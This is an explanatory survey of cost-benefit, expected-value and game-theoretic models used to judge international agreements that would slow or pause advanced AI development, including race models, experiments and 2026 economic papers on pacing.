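# Cost-Benefit and Expected-Value Analyses of International AI Agreements

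## What a cost-benefit analysis of an AI agreement has to compare

Cost-benefit and expected-value analyses of international AI agreements assess whether the world would be better off if two or more countries accepted limits on the development of advanced AI, and how much would be worth giving up for those limits. The countries might slow development, cap how capable systems may become, or pause development entirely. Such limits count as an agreement if they are binding or verifiable, and the agreement includes whatever body enforces them. Supporters most want to prevent catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI.

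Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would deprive humanity of benefits such as medical cures or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. But he also calls building AI too fast reckless, and he wants developers to slow down. A cost-benefit analysis, unlike an essay, has to express these considerations in one unit and subtract the harms of slowing down from the benefits.

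### Expected value and the counterfactual

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected value of minus $10. An analyst can use this method without believing that the bad outcome is likely, but needs a probability for it and a measure of how bad it would be.

The meaning of such a probability is less obvious for an event without precedent. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, suggest imagining an enormous set of worlds like ours that differ only in the things we are unsure about, with each possibility appearing in proportion to the evidence for it. A policy that lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would then prevent a catastrophe in one of every thousand worlds.

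To say that an agreement prevents harm is to compare it with what would happen without the agreement. That alternative need not be an all-out race. According to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost". If companies would have paused anyway, the pause does not count as a benefit of a treaty that orders it. But OpenAI also complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A treaty's benefits could include the restraint of companies that would otherwise have continued.

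The baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe without the agreement. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. None has ever happened, so analysts cannot estimate the risk from historical frequency. For AI, Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% over the next century. Ord multiplied a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance that such AI, if developed, destroys humanity's long-term potential. Halving the second factor gives 5%, which was also the median answer when a 2022 survey asked machine-learning researchers about the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

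### Risk that builds up over time

A single percentage for a century leaves out when the danger falls, and timing is most of what a pause changes. Modellers therefore use the hazard, the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe within the period is

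P = 1 − e^(−H)

The formula follows from multiplying chances of survival. With a hazard of h per year, the chance of surviving a short time dt is 1 − h·dt, and the product of these chances over the whole period tends to e^(−H) as dt shrinks. A hazard of 2% a year for ten years gives H = 0.2 and P = 18.1%. Adding the yearly risks would give 20%, which is too high because a world that ends in year three faces no risk in year eight. The two figures nearly agree when H is small, but when H is 2, addition gives 200% and the formula gives 86%.

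Shulman and Thornley convert risk over the century into risk per decade in the same way. They combine Ord's 10% risk from AI with 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war, which gives about 17% for the century. They then solve 1 − (1 − x)^10 = 17% to get a risk of about 1.85% per decade. This calculation assumes that every decade is equally dangerous, which they give reasons to doubt, since the critical period for AI may be more than ten years away and later generations may be better prepared.

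For an agreement, how the hazard changes over time matters as much as its level. Suppose the hazard would be 2% a year for a decade, and a five-year agreement halves it to 1% while it lasts. The cumulative hazard, H, falls from 0.20 to 0.15, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.2 percentage points, from 18.1% to 13.9%. But suppose that when the agreement lapses, developers rush to use the chips and ideas they have stored up, and the hazard rises to 3% a year for the remaining five years. H is then back at 0.20, and the agreement has delayed some of the risk without reducing the total.

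### Pricing a life, and a later life

Governments use the value of a statistical life to put a monetary value on a reduction in risk. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies infer this value mainly from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay, while European agencies tend to ask people directly. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

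Shulman and Thornley apply the low end of that range to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. Cutting the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion. That benefit may arrive only at the end of the decade, so they discount it by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting. At 7% a year, the highest rate that the White House's regulatory office prescribes, $1.27 trillion in ten years is worth $646 billion today. The package costs less than $400 billion, so its expected benefit exceeds its cost. By the same test, the smallest risk cut that would justify spending the full $400 billion is about 0.06 percentage points, or one chance in 1,600.

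That threshold does not carry over to a treaty. The AI items in the package are research on safety and governance, with a budget of up to $10 billion, and this research does not delay new medicines. An agreement that slows AI does, so the discount rate affects its costs as well as its benefits. Postponing a benefit by two years reduces its present value by about 6% at a discount rate of 3%, and by about 13% at 7%. The value of a statistical life is also hard to apply here because it is estimated from people's choices about tiny risks, and they might not price a one-in-ten chance of death at the same rate. The economist Charles Jones nonetheless uses it to analyze extinction risk from AI.

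The analysis also has to specify whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, as the term is used here, only people alive now count. On an impersonal view, everyone who might ever live counts, so the loss from extinction includes all the good lives that would have followed. Shulman and Thornley want a case for government action that works without the impersonal view. They find one for their package, because about 80% of the American life-years saved would go to Americans already living, which leaves $517 billion of benefit against the $400 billion cost. They also think the impersonal argument would justify too much. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should impose extreme burdens on its citizens for minuscule cuts in risk, and no democracy would keep such a policy. The burdens they list include very cautious regulation of technology, which might deprive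 people alive today of cures and longer lives.

### The ledger as one inequality

An agreement is worth having if

(p₀ − p₁) × V > D + C + q × G

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| p₀ | baseline risk: probability of catastrophe without the agreement | 10% |
| p₁ | probability of catastrophe with the agreement | unknown |
| V | loss if catastrophe happens | 100 |
| D | expected loss from delayed benefits of AI | 2 |
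| C | cost of verification and enforcement | 1 |
| q | probability of a governance failure that only the agreement brings about | 2% |
| G | loss if that failure happens | 50 |

Every loss has to be in the same unit, discounted to the same date and counted for the same people. The example values are round numbers picked to keep the arithmetic easy.

C includes the secrets a country gives up to inspectors as well as the inspectors' salaries. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that AI is a general-purpose technology with both civilian and military uses, which makes cheating hard to detect and states reluctant to disclose what they have.

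Governance failure means harm caused by the agreement, such as a lasting tyranny that develops from the enforcement body or a ban that is never lifted. A pause that raises the risk of catastrophe is also a governance failure, but its harm is already included in p₁ and should not be counted again in G. Because tyranny could also arise without a treaty, q includes only the probability that the agreement adds.

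Dividing both sides by V gives the break-even value of the risk reduction:

p₀ − p₁ > (D + C + q × G) / V = (2 + 1 + 1) / 100 = 4%

So the agreement has to cut the risk by more than four percentage points. That is more than two-fifths of the risk if the baseline is 10%, and more than a fifth if it is 20%. If the baseline is 3%, the agreement fails the cost-benefit test even if it eliminates the risk. The five-year agreement with the halved hazard would just pass, because it cuts the risk by 4.2 points. With the rush at the end, it would produce a net loss of four units.

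One can solve for any other input instead. If the agreement cuts the risk by five percentage points, its benefits exceed its costs as long as q is below 4%. Someone who thinks lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction would set G at 100, which lowers that limit to 2%.

Moving from the person-affecting to the impersonal view changes the scale of some entries and not others. If V rises tenfold, to 1,000, because future generations now count, and nothing else changes, the required risk cut falls from 4 points to 0.4. But a permanent tyranny or ban also harms future generations. If G rises tenfold as well, the right-hand side becomes 2 + 1 + 10, and the required cut is 1.3 points. The impersonal view therefore shrinks the harm from delay relative to V, but not the harm from permanent mistakes in government.

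The inequality can also hold for the world but fail for a single country. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, the measure is too expensive for the United States alone but worth funding for a coalition that shares the cost. An agreement may therefore be worthwhile for all parties combined and still need a division of costs that each would accept.

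### Cost-benefit analysis, cost-effectiveness and precaution

Cost-benefit analysis is used to judge whether something is worth doing at all. Cost-effectiveness analysis is used to find the cheapest way to reach a fixed goal. If two treaties would each cut the risk by four points, one at a cost of three units and the other at five, the cheaper treaty is more cost-effective. That ranking does not show that a four-point reduction is worth three units. Precaution is a rule for acting when the probabilities are still unknown.

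International lawyers have developed the precautionary principle mostly in environmental cases. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, scientific uncertainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". The 1992 UN climate convention has similar wording. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) stress that "cost-effective" in these texts does not mean that a measure must pass a cost-benefit test. They cite a 2000 communication in which the European Commission declined to reduce the matter to such a test. They conclude that states already have a duty to regulate AI against the risk of extinction.

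That conclusion goes further than settled law. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as a general or customary rule. The law of the sea tribunal held in 2024 that states must apply it to marine pollution from greenhouse gases, but lawyers still disagree about whether the principle obliges states to act or only excuses them for acting. Under the strongest reading of the principle, developers would have to prove a system safe before selling it. Druzin and colleagues find that logical for AI but concede that it lacks enough international support.

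Critics reply with a cost-benefit argument. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, weighs the certain benefits of AI against a danger on which experts have reached no consensus, and would put off regulation until governments know more. His argument assumes that waiting is safe, which is disputed when the feared damage is irreversible. Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, takes a milder position. He objects that its strong form forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between", but accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can state. His objection still applies to an AI treaty. A treaty could lead to lasting tyranny, which is also irreversible, so a rule against irreversible risks counts against both signing and not signing, and someone has to compare the risks of each.

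A break-even value helps here because it replaces an unknown probability with a threshold. Shulman and Thornley say of their own estimates that it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. Whether the threshold is low depends on D, C, q and G.

### Where the numbers come from

Some figures in this field are results derived from a model, such as the 1.85% per decade, which follows from the 17% and the assumption of constant risk. Others are inputs that an author has chosen for illustration, like the 2% for q above. A third group consists of judgments by forecasters and other experts, such as Ord's 10%. A single figure can combine these types. The $646 billion looks like an economic finding, but it depends both on a price per life based on observed behaviour and on a risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley put forward as a low bar. Their own best guess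 is 0.5 points, which would multiply the answer by five.

Expert judgments need particular care. Shulman and Thornley warn that machine-learning researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the wording of a question changed slightly. Some judgments also come without numbers. In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read out a warning from his government's AI Security Institute that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to control them. The institute believes this but remains "highly uncertain", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Using this warning in the inequality would require inventing a value for p₀.

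As of early December 2026, no one had measured how an AI agreement affects the risk of catastrophe, because no country had tried one. The closest thing in law is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, adopted in May 2024. It is binding and requires its parties to consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or ban, but Druzin and colleagues note that it does not specifically address extinction.

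The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have only limited agreements with each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold talks. They also planned a channel for reporting incidents. According to War on the Rocks, neither arrangement has any means of verification or enforcement, and neither would restrain development. In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement that included this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

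Wider talks have not produced limits either. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) describes a UN conference that set a 2028 deadline for developing a possible accord on autonomous weapons, without committing to binding rules. Britain hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims for the compact, including human control and independent checks on developers. Krasodomski (2026) points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of the United States and China for this, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

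## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman race model and its international successors

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a few equations to model why competing AI developers would take risks that all of them would rather avoid. Modelling such a race is one way to study how an agreement might change the probability of catastrophe. The report became a journal article in 2016, and later authors have adapted the model to rivalry between states.

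### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

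A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The upper limit on capability, µ, determines how much capability counts compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. That point outweighs any possible difference in capability when µ is 0.1, but it seldom changes the winner when µ is 10.

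### Equilibrium safety and the risk of disaster

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose that every team knows every capability, and that the leader is Δ ahead of the second team. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It prefers not to compete as long as

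(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), or 1 if its lead is at least e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it sets safety at 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5 instead, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

Averaging over all possible leads gives the risk before anyone knows who is ahead. When µ is at least e, this is

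risk = 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)µ^n)

With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 41.7%.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams therefore choose s = µ/(e × n), where the gain and loss balance, or complete safety if that number is above 1.

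In an intermediate case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability c then chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weak teams take more risk than strong ones.

The table gives the results of the formulas for all three cases with µ = 2. The inputs are illustrative, so the percentages are not estimates of the risk from AI.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows all |
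|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44.4% | 45.2% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk, or leaves it at zero, in every column. Adding teams raises the risk here, but lowers it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams gamble and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

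The same reasoning explains why knowing rivals' capabilities can be dangerous. A strong team that knows only its own capability expects to win and keeps its precautions, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. If capabilities are public, two strong teams may find that they are almost equal, and both cut corners. As µ grows, the chance that all n teams are weak shrinks in proportion to 1/µ^n, while the chance that the top two are almost equal shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ.

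In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, than when they know only their own or everyone's. But it can be lower when teams know everyone's capabilities than when they know only their own. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 55.6% when each team knows only its own capability and 41.7% when it knows both.

### Races that luck can decide

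Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. Their two competitors are states racing for a military technology, and the probability that a state wins depends on how far its score is ahead:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

They call m the decisiveness of the race. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at m = 1 and 65% of the time at m = 6. As m tends to infinity, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

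Decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners improves a state's odds of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with decisiveness (m) whenever states do not know each other's capabilities, unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that a fully decisive race is riskier than one decided by luck. In their simulations of the public case, risk mostly rises with m but dips slightly at very high values.

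Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. With µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public capabilities are riskier than private ones when m is above 6, and safer when it is below. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from nearly level states, which restore their precautions quickly once luck matters more. When capabilities are private, it comes from weak states that gamble because they believe they are behind, and they respond more slowly. The threshold of 6 is specific to these inputs, but in general openness helps in early, uncertain research and can do harm near the end of the race.

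They illustrate this with Cold War history. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production without proof, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In contrast, the launch of Sputnik publicly revealed a close competitor and set off the space race. The cases fit the model, but they were chosen as illustrations, and four cases in all are too few to test it.

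Two extensions of the model matter for a treaty. In the first, the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster, as when both states run dangerous tests. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, and the race becomes riskier. In the second, states differ in how much they fear a disaster. The authors suggest that democracies may fear it more than autocracies do. In the model, a cautious state lowers its own safety when it faces a less cautious rival.

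### Safety research and subsidies that backfire

In the models so far, competitors choose their level of safety while the technology stays the same. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states learn over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. If it waits, it may learn enough to deploy without risk, but its rival may win first.

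Better safety engineering can make this race more dangerous, an effect called risk compensation. In one of their examples, one state starts with a lead, enmity is 0.3, and deploying the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. If the strongest version carries a risk above about 20%, both states hold off, and they deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If that risk is below about 17%, both deploy the strongest version they have at every stage. Researchers who reduce the risk from 21% to 16% therefore increase the overall probability of disaster, because both states become willing to deploy the strongest version.

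The result is conditional, because once both states deploy their strongest versions, every further safety improvement lowers the overall risk. Strong enmity brings states to that point sooner, so safety research is more likely to help bitter rivals than mild ones. Stafford and colleagues also assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium when several exist.

Stafford and colleagues disagree in part with the earlier models about close races. They find that a race can be safer if the laggard catches up, when enmity is high and even the laggard's inferior technology has a good chance of working. A state that is behind gambles on technology it barely understands, but once it catches up, it can get the same performance with less risk. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a laggard that catches up gains no such knowledge, so a narrower gap only intensifies competition. If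 enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning, Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race is more dangerous.

Not every model implies that a dangerous enough technology deters its developers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyzes a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and all players share the catastrophe. A higher shared risk widens the range of conditions in which players deploy early even though they expect a loss from doing so, because the advantage of coming first leaves too little value in waiting. Whether danger produces restraint thus depends on what a state expects to have left if it waits and its rival does not.

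Subsidies can also backfire. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied how the price of computing power affects competitors who divide their spending between safety and performance. Subsidizing a competitor that is much more safety-conscious or productive than the others often improves safety, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat better can often be harmful. Jensen and colleagues computed the equilibria numerically for particular inputs, so the results show possible outcomes but give no general rule for choosing whom to support. They are still a reason for caution about agreements that give cheap computing power to whichever party looks slightly more responsible.

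### Why regulating every race can do harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaced players who calculate their best strategy with a simulated population of developers who tend to copy whoever does well. Pairs of developers race through a series of steps towards a large prize. Careless developers move f times as fast as careful ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their winnings.

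In a short race, the final prize matters far more than income along the way. If everyone is careless, prizes arrive f times as fast, but developers keep them only with probability 1 − p. Universal caution is better for the group if 1 > f(1 − p), that is, if p > 1 − 1/f.

Developers may not end up with what is best for the group. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a careful or a careless rival. A careful developer shares the prize equally with a careful rival and gets nothing against a careless one. A careless developer gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one. It gets there f times as fast, but keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Caution spreads only if 1/2 > (1 + 1/2) × f × (1 − p), which means p > 1 − 1/(3f).

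With f = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers become careful without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, caution would be better for all developers but carelessness spreads, so regulation helps. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that carelessness is better for the group, and requiring caution would reduce welfare. In long races, where income along the way matters more than the prize, careful developers tend to do well without help, and under some conditions Han and colleagues would encourage more risk-taking.

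The finding about low-risk races does not apply to extinction, because welfare in this model is the average payoff of the developers and leaves out everyone else. The results also hold when the racers share the damage from a setback, but outsiders still lose nothing in that version. If a disaster also caused outsiders losses worth ten times the prize, the 33% threshold would fall to 33%/11, or about 3%. The argument against regulation is therefore strongest for agreements that also restrict AI systems with little potential for catastrophe.

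### Experiments with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar race online. They analyzed 338 participants, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round both players chose between "Safe", which moved them forward one step, and "Unsafe", which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but the winner risked losing everything, and this risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

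The data did not support the study's main preregistered hypotheses. People played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their rivals. In the most detailed regression, a player who was level with the rival and had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of playing Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, was weaker. It only just reached statistical significance in that regression, and did not in a version that left out the player's first move. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these associations proves a causal effect. A reckless winner could also lose only their own money. The experiment is therefore some evidence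 that people match each other's recklessness, but it did not test whether they would risk a shared catastrophe.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the game and added versions with three to five players. They first checked whether the models understood the game. Some could recall the rules but made mistakes when tracking the state of the race or calculating expected payoffs, and rewording the game could change their moves. The models had no common strategy, and Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players. Pham and colleagues present the results as exploratory and do not treat language models as substitutes for people. The experiment gives little support to the prediction that extra competitors make a race more dangerous, though it is again an imperfect test because the risk in the game is private.

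### What the race models imply for an agreement

In the original model, an agreement that holds every team to complete safety eliminates the risk. It does not change which team wins, because every team's score falls by the same amount relative to its capability. With two teams, µ = 2, an enmity of 1 and public capabilities, the agreement would reduce the probability of disaster by 41.7 percentage points (p₀ − p₁). Before the teams know who is ahead, each expects a payoff of 0.29 without the agreement and 0.5 with it, so both should want to sign.

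This gap depends heavily on the inputs. At an enmity of 0.5, it is 22.9 points if µ is 2 and 9.7 points if µ is 5. It drops below the example ledger's four-point break-even value once µ exceeds about 12. Nobody knows what µ is for AI, or has shown that a single number can represent it.

A team that wants the agreement may still gain by breaking it. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead, enmity is 1, and both teams have promised complete safety. The laggard gets nothing if it complies. If it secretly lowers its safety to just under 0.7, it wins the race and has almost a 70% chance of success, while everyone faces a 30% chance of disaster. The model has no inspections or penalties to prevent this. Inspections might also reveal that the rivals are nearly level. According to the results of Emery-Xu and colleagues, this is most dangerous in a decisive race if the limits then collapse.

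Some agreements would reduce the temptation instead of policing it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise that the winner will give part of its prize to good causes. If competitors valued those donations as much as their own profits, pledging half the prize would halve the effective enmity, and the risk in the two-team example would fall from 41.7% to 22.9%. If they valued the donations less, the reduction would be smaller. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner would also have to honour the pledge after gaining enough power to ignore it. *The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of leadership are high, this depends on the size of the gap between the rivals.

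The original model also leaves out time. A safe AI is worth 1 whenever it arrives, so the ledger's cost of delay, D, is zero by assumption. Developers can always choose s = 1, which implies that they already know how to build a safe system and need only accept a slower pace. If they do not know how, even a perfectly enforced safety standard would leave some risk, and an agreement could reduce it further only by giving researchers time. Representing that benefit requires a model in which safety research advances while developers wait. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) does this in a model where two firms choose their speed at every date.

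## Two 2026 models of AI firms that share the risk of disaster

In September 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They ask when firms that care only about profit would slow AI development on their own, which affects how much an agreement is worth. In November, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published two papers that help estimate the added value of a common rule, meaning one limit on development speed that binds every competitor. None of the three papers has been peer reviewed. Gan discloses that Anthropic's AI system Claude helped him derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the drafts, and says he checked all its output.

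### Capability, safety and profit

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is its starting level plus the progress it has made since. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, both firms face the same hazard of disaster, which may grow with the firm's distance from the threshold. The hazard continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

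Until then, a firm with capability A facing a rival with capability B earns, at each moment,

profit = e^(αA − βB)

where α is greater than β. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. If both advance at full speed, their profits grow at rate α − β.

Suppose both firms start at the threshold. If they keep exactly level with it, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, they face no hazard and their profits grow at g(α − β). Racing forever gives them faster growth but exposes them to disaster. The effective hazard puts that danger into a single number. It is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise over time. With a discount rate of r, the two options are worth the following per unit of current profit:

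pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing = 1 / (r − (α − β) + effective hazard)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that the firms get from racing together.

### When firms slow down without a treaty

Below this cutoff, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not. Above a second cutoff, (1 − g)α, firms can sustain pacing, and racing by both is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, either outcome is possible. The second cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up growth at rate α while its rival's progress keeps reducing its profit.

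In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and r is 3, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. With an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.4 to each firm and racing only 0.345. Yet if each expects the other to race, both race. If a firm with a small lead instead waits at the threshold until its racing rival catches up, and then races too, it gets 0.340, which is less than it would get by racing from the start.

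Between the cutoffs, an agreement could help the firms settle on pacing, and the threat of a renewed race could then keep them pacing. Above the upper cutoff, firms may slow down without an agreement. Below the lower cutoff, each firm has a reason to break an agreement, so it needs enforcement.

That last region may include very dangerous races, because firms in the model lose only their own profits in a disaster. With the inputs above and a constant hazard of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 33% per unit of time, and the firms still race. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took society's losses into account. The firms also prefer to keep racing if capabilities start far above the threshold, because a pause would take too long to restore safety.

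Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4, because racing then adds less growth. Safety progress also makes a race less dangerous, but it reduces the gains from racing at least as much. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, better safety engineering could lead both sides to deploy their most dangerous systems.

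Fudenberg and Koh model AI firms and say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments care about security as well as profit, and nobody has estimated α and β for them.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

The model so far assumes that each firm can see its rival's capability. In an extension, a new system stays hidden until the firm deploys it after a fixed lag. This allows a breakout, in which one party secretly advances while the others keep to the agreement. By the time the rival notices, the firm has gained a lead of (1 − g) times the lag, which it keeps even if the rival then races.

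With the inputs above and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula implies that firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is at most 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit drops to 0.09. Firms can sustain pacing whatever the lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, and cannot sustain it at all if the hazard is below the lower one. Early warning is therefore most valuable when pacing is only slightly better than racing.

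Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the firms could reveal progress before deployment. In their model, this openness allows a firm to respond before its rival has built up a lead, although openness could make a decisive race more dangerous in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an earlier model in which a firm that stops cannot restart. There, too, delay is harmful, because the risk of disaster rises if firms learn late that a rival has stopped.

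### When a month of delay lowers the risk

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at a fixed speed, so waiting always helps it catch up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the case for delay depends on how productive safety research is, which the paper treats as unknown.

Gan models a takeoff period that starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, a lab gives 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to research that makes AI more capable, and 5% to safety research. The takeoff then lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe, with three-quarters of the cumulative hazard in the last three months. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments about a scenario rather than estimates from data, and Gan takes them from a worked example in the AI Futures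 Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026).

The hazard has two parts. State hazard is the danger from having systems of a given capability in use, so it builds up with time. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger system. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

A pause stops the step hazard and gives researchers time to add to S, but the state hazard continues. Suppose development resumes afterwards at its old pace. A short pause then lowers the total hazard if

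m × A > w

where m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start of the takeoff, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month of pause removes about 0.117 of cumulative hazard. By month 15.9 the balance has reversed. The existing system is then dangerous to keep in use, and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. If the lab moves its idle research computers to safety work, the turning point comes at month 16.7. If it uses all its computers to serve customers, it comes at month 14.8.

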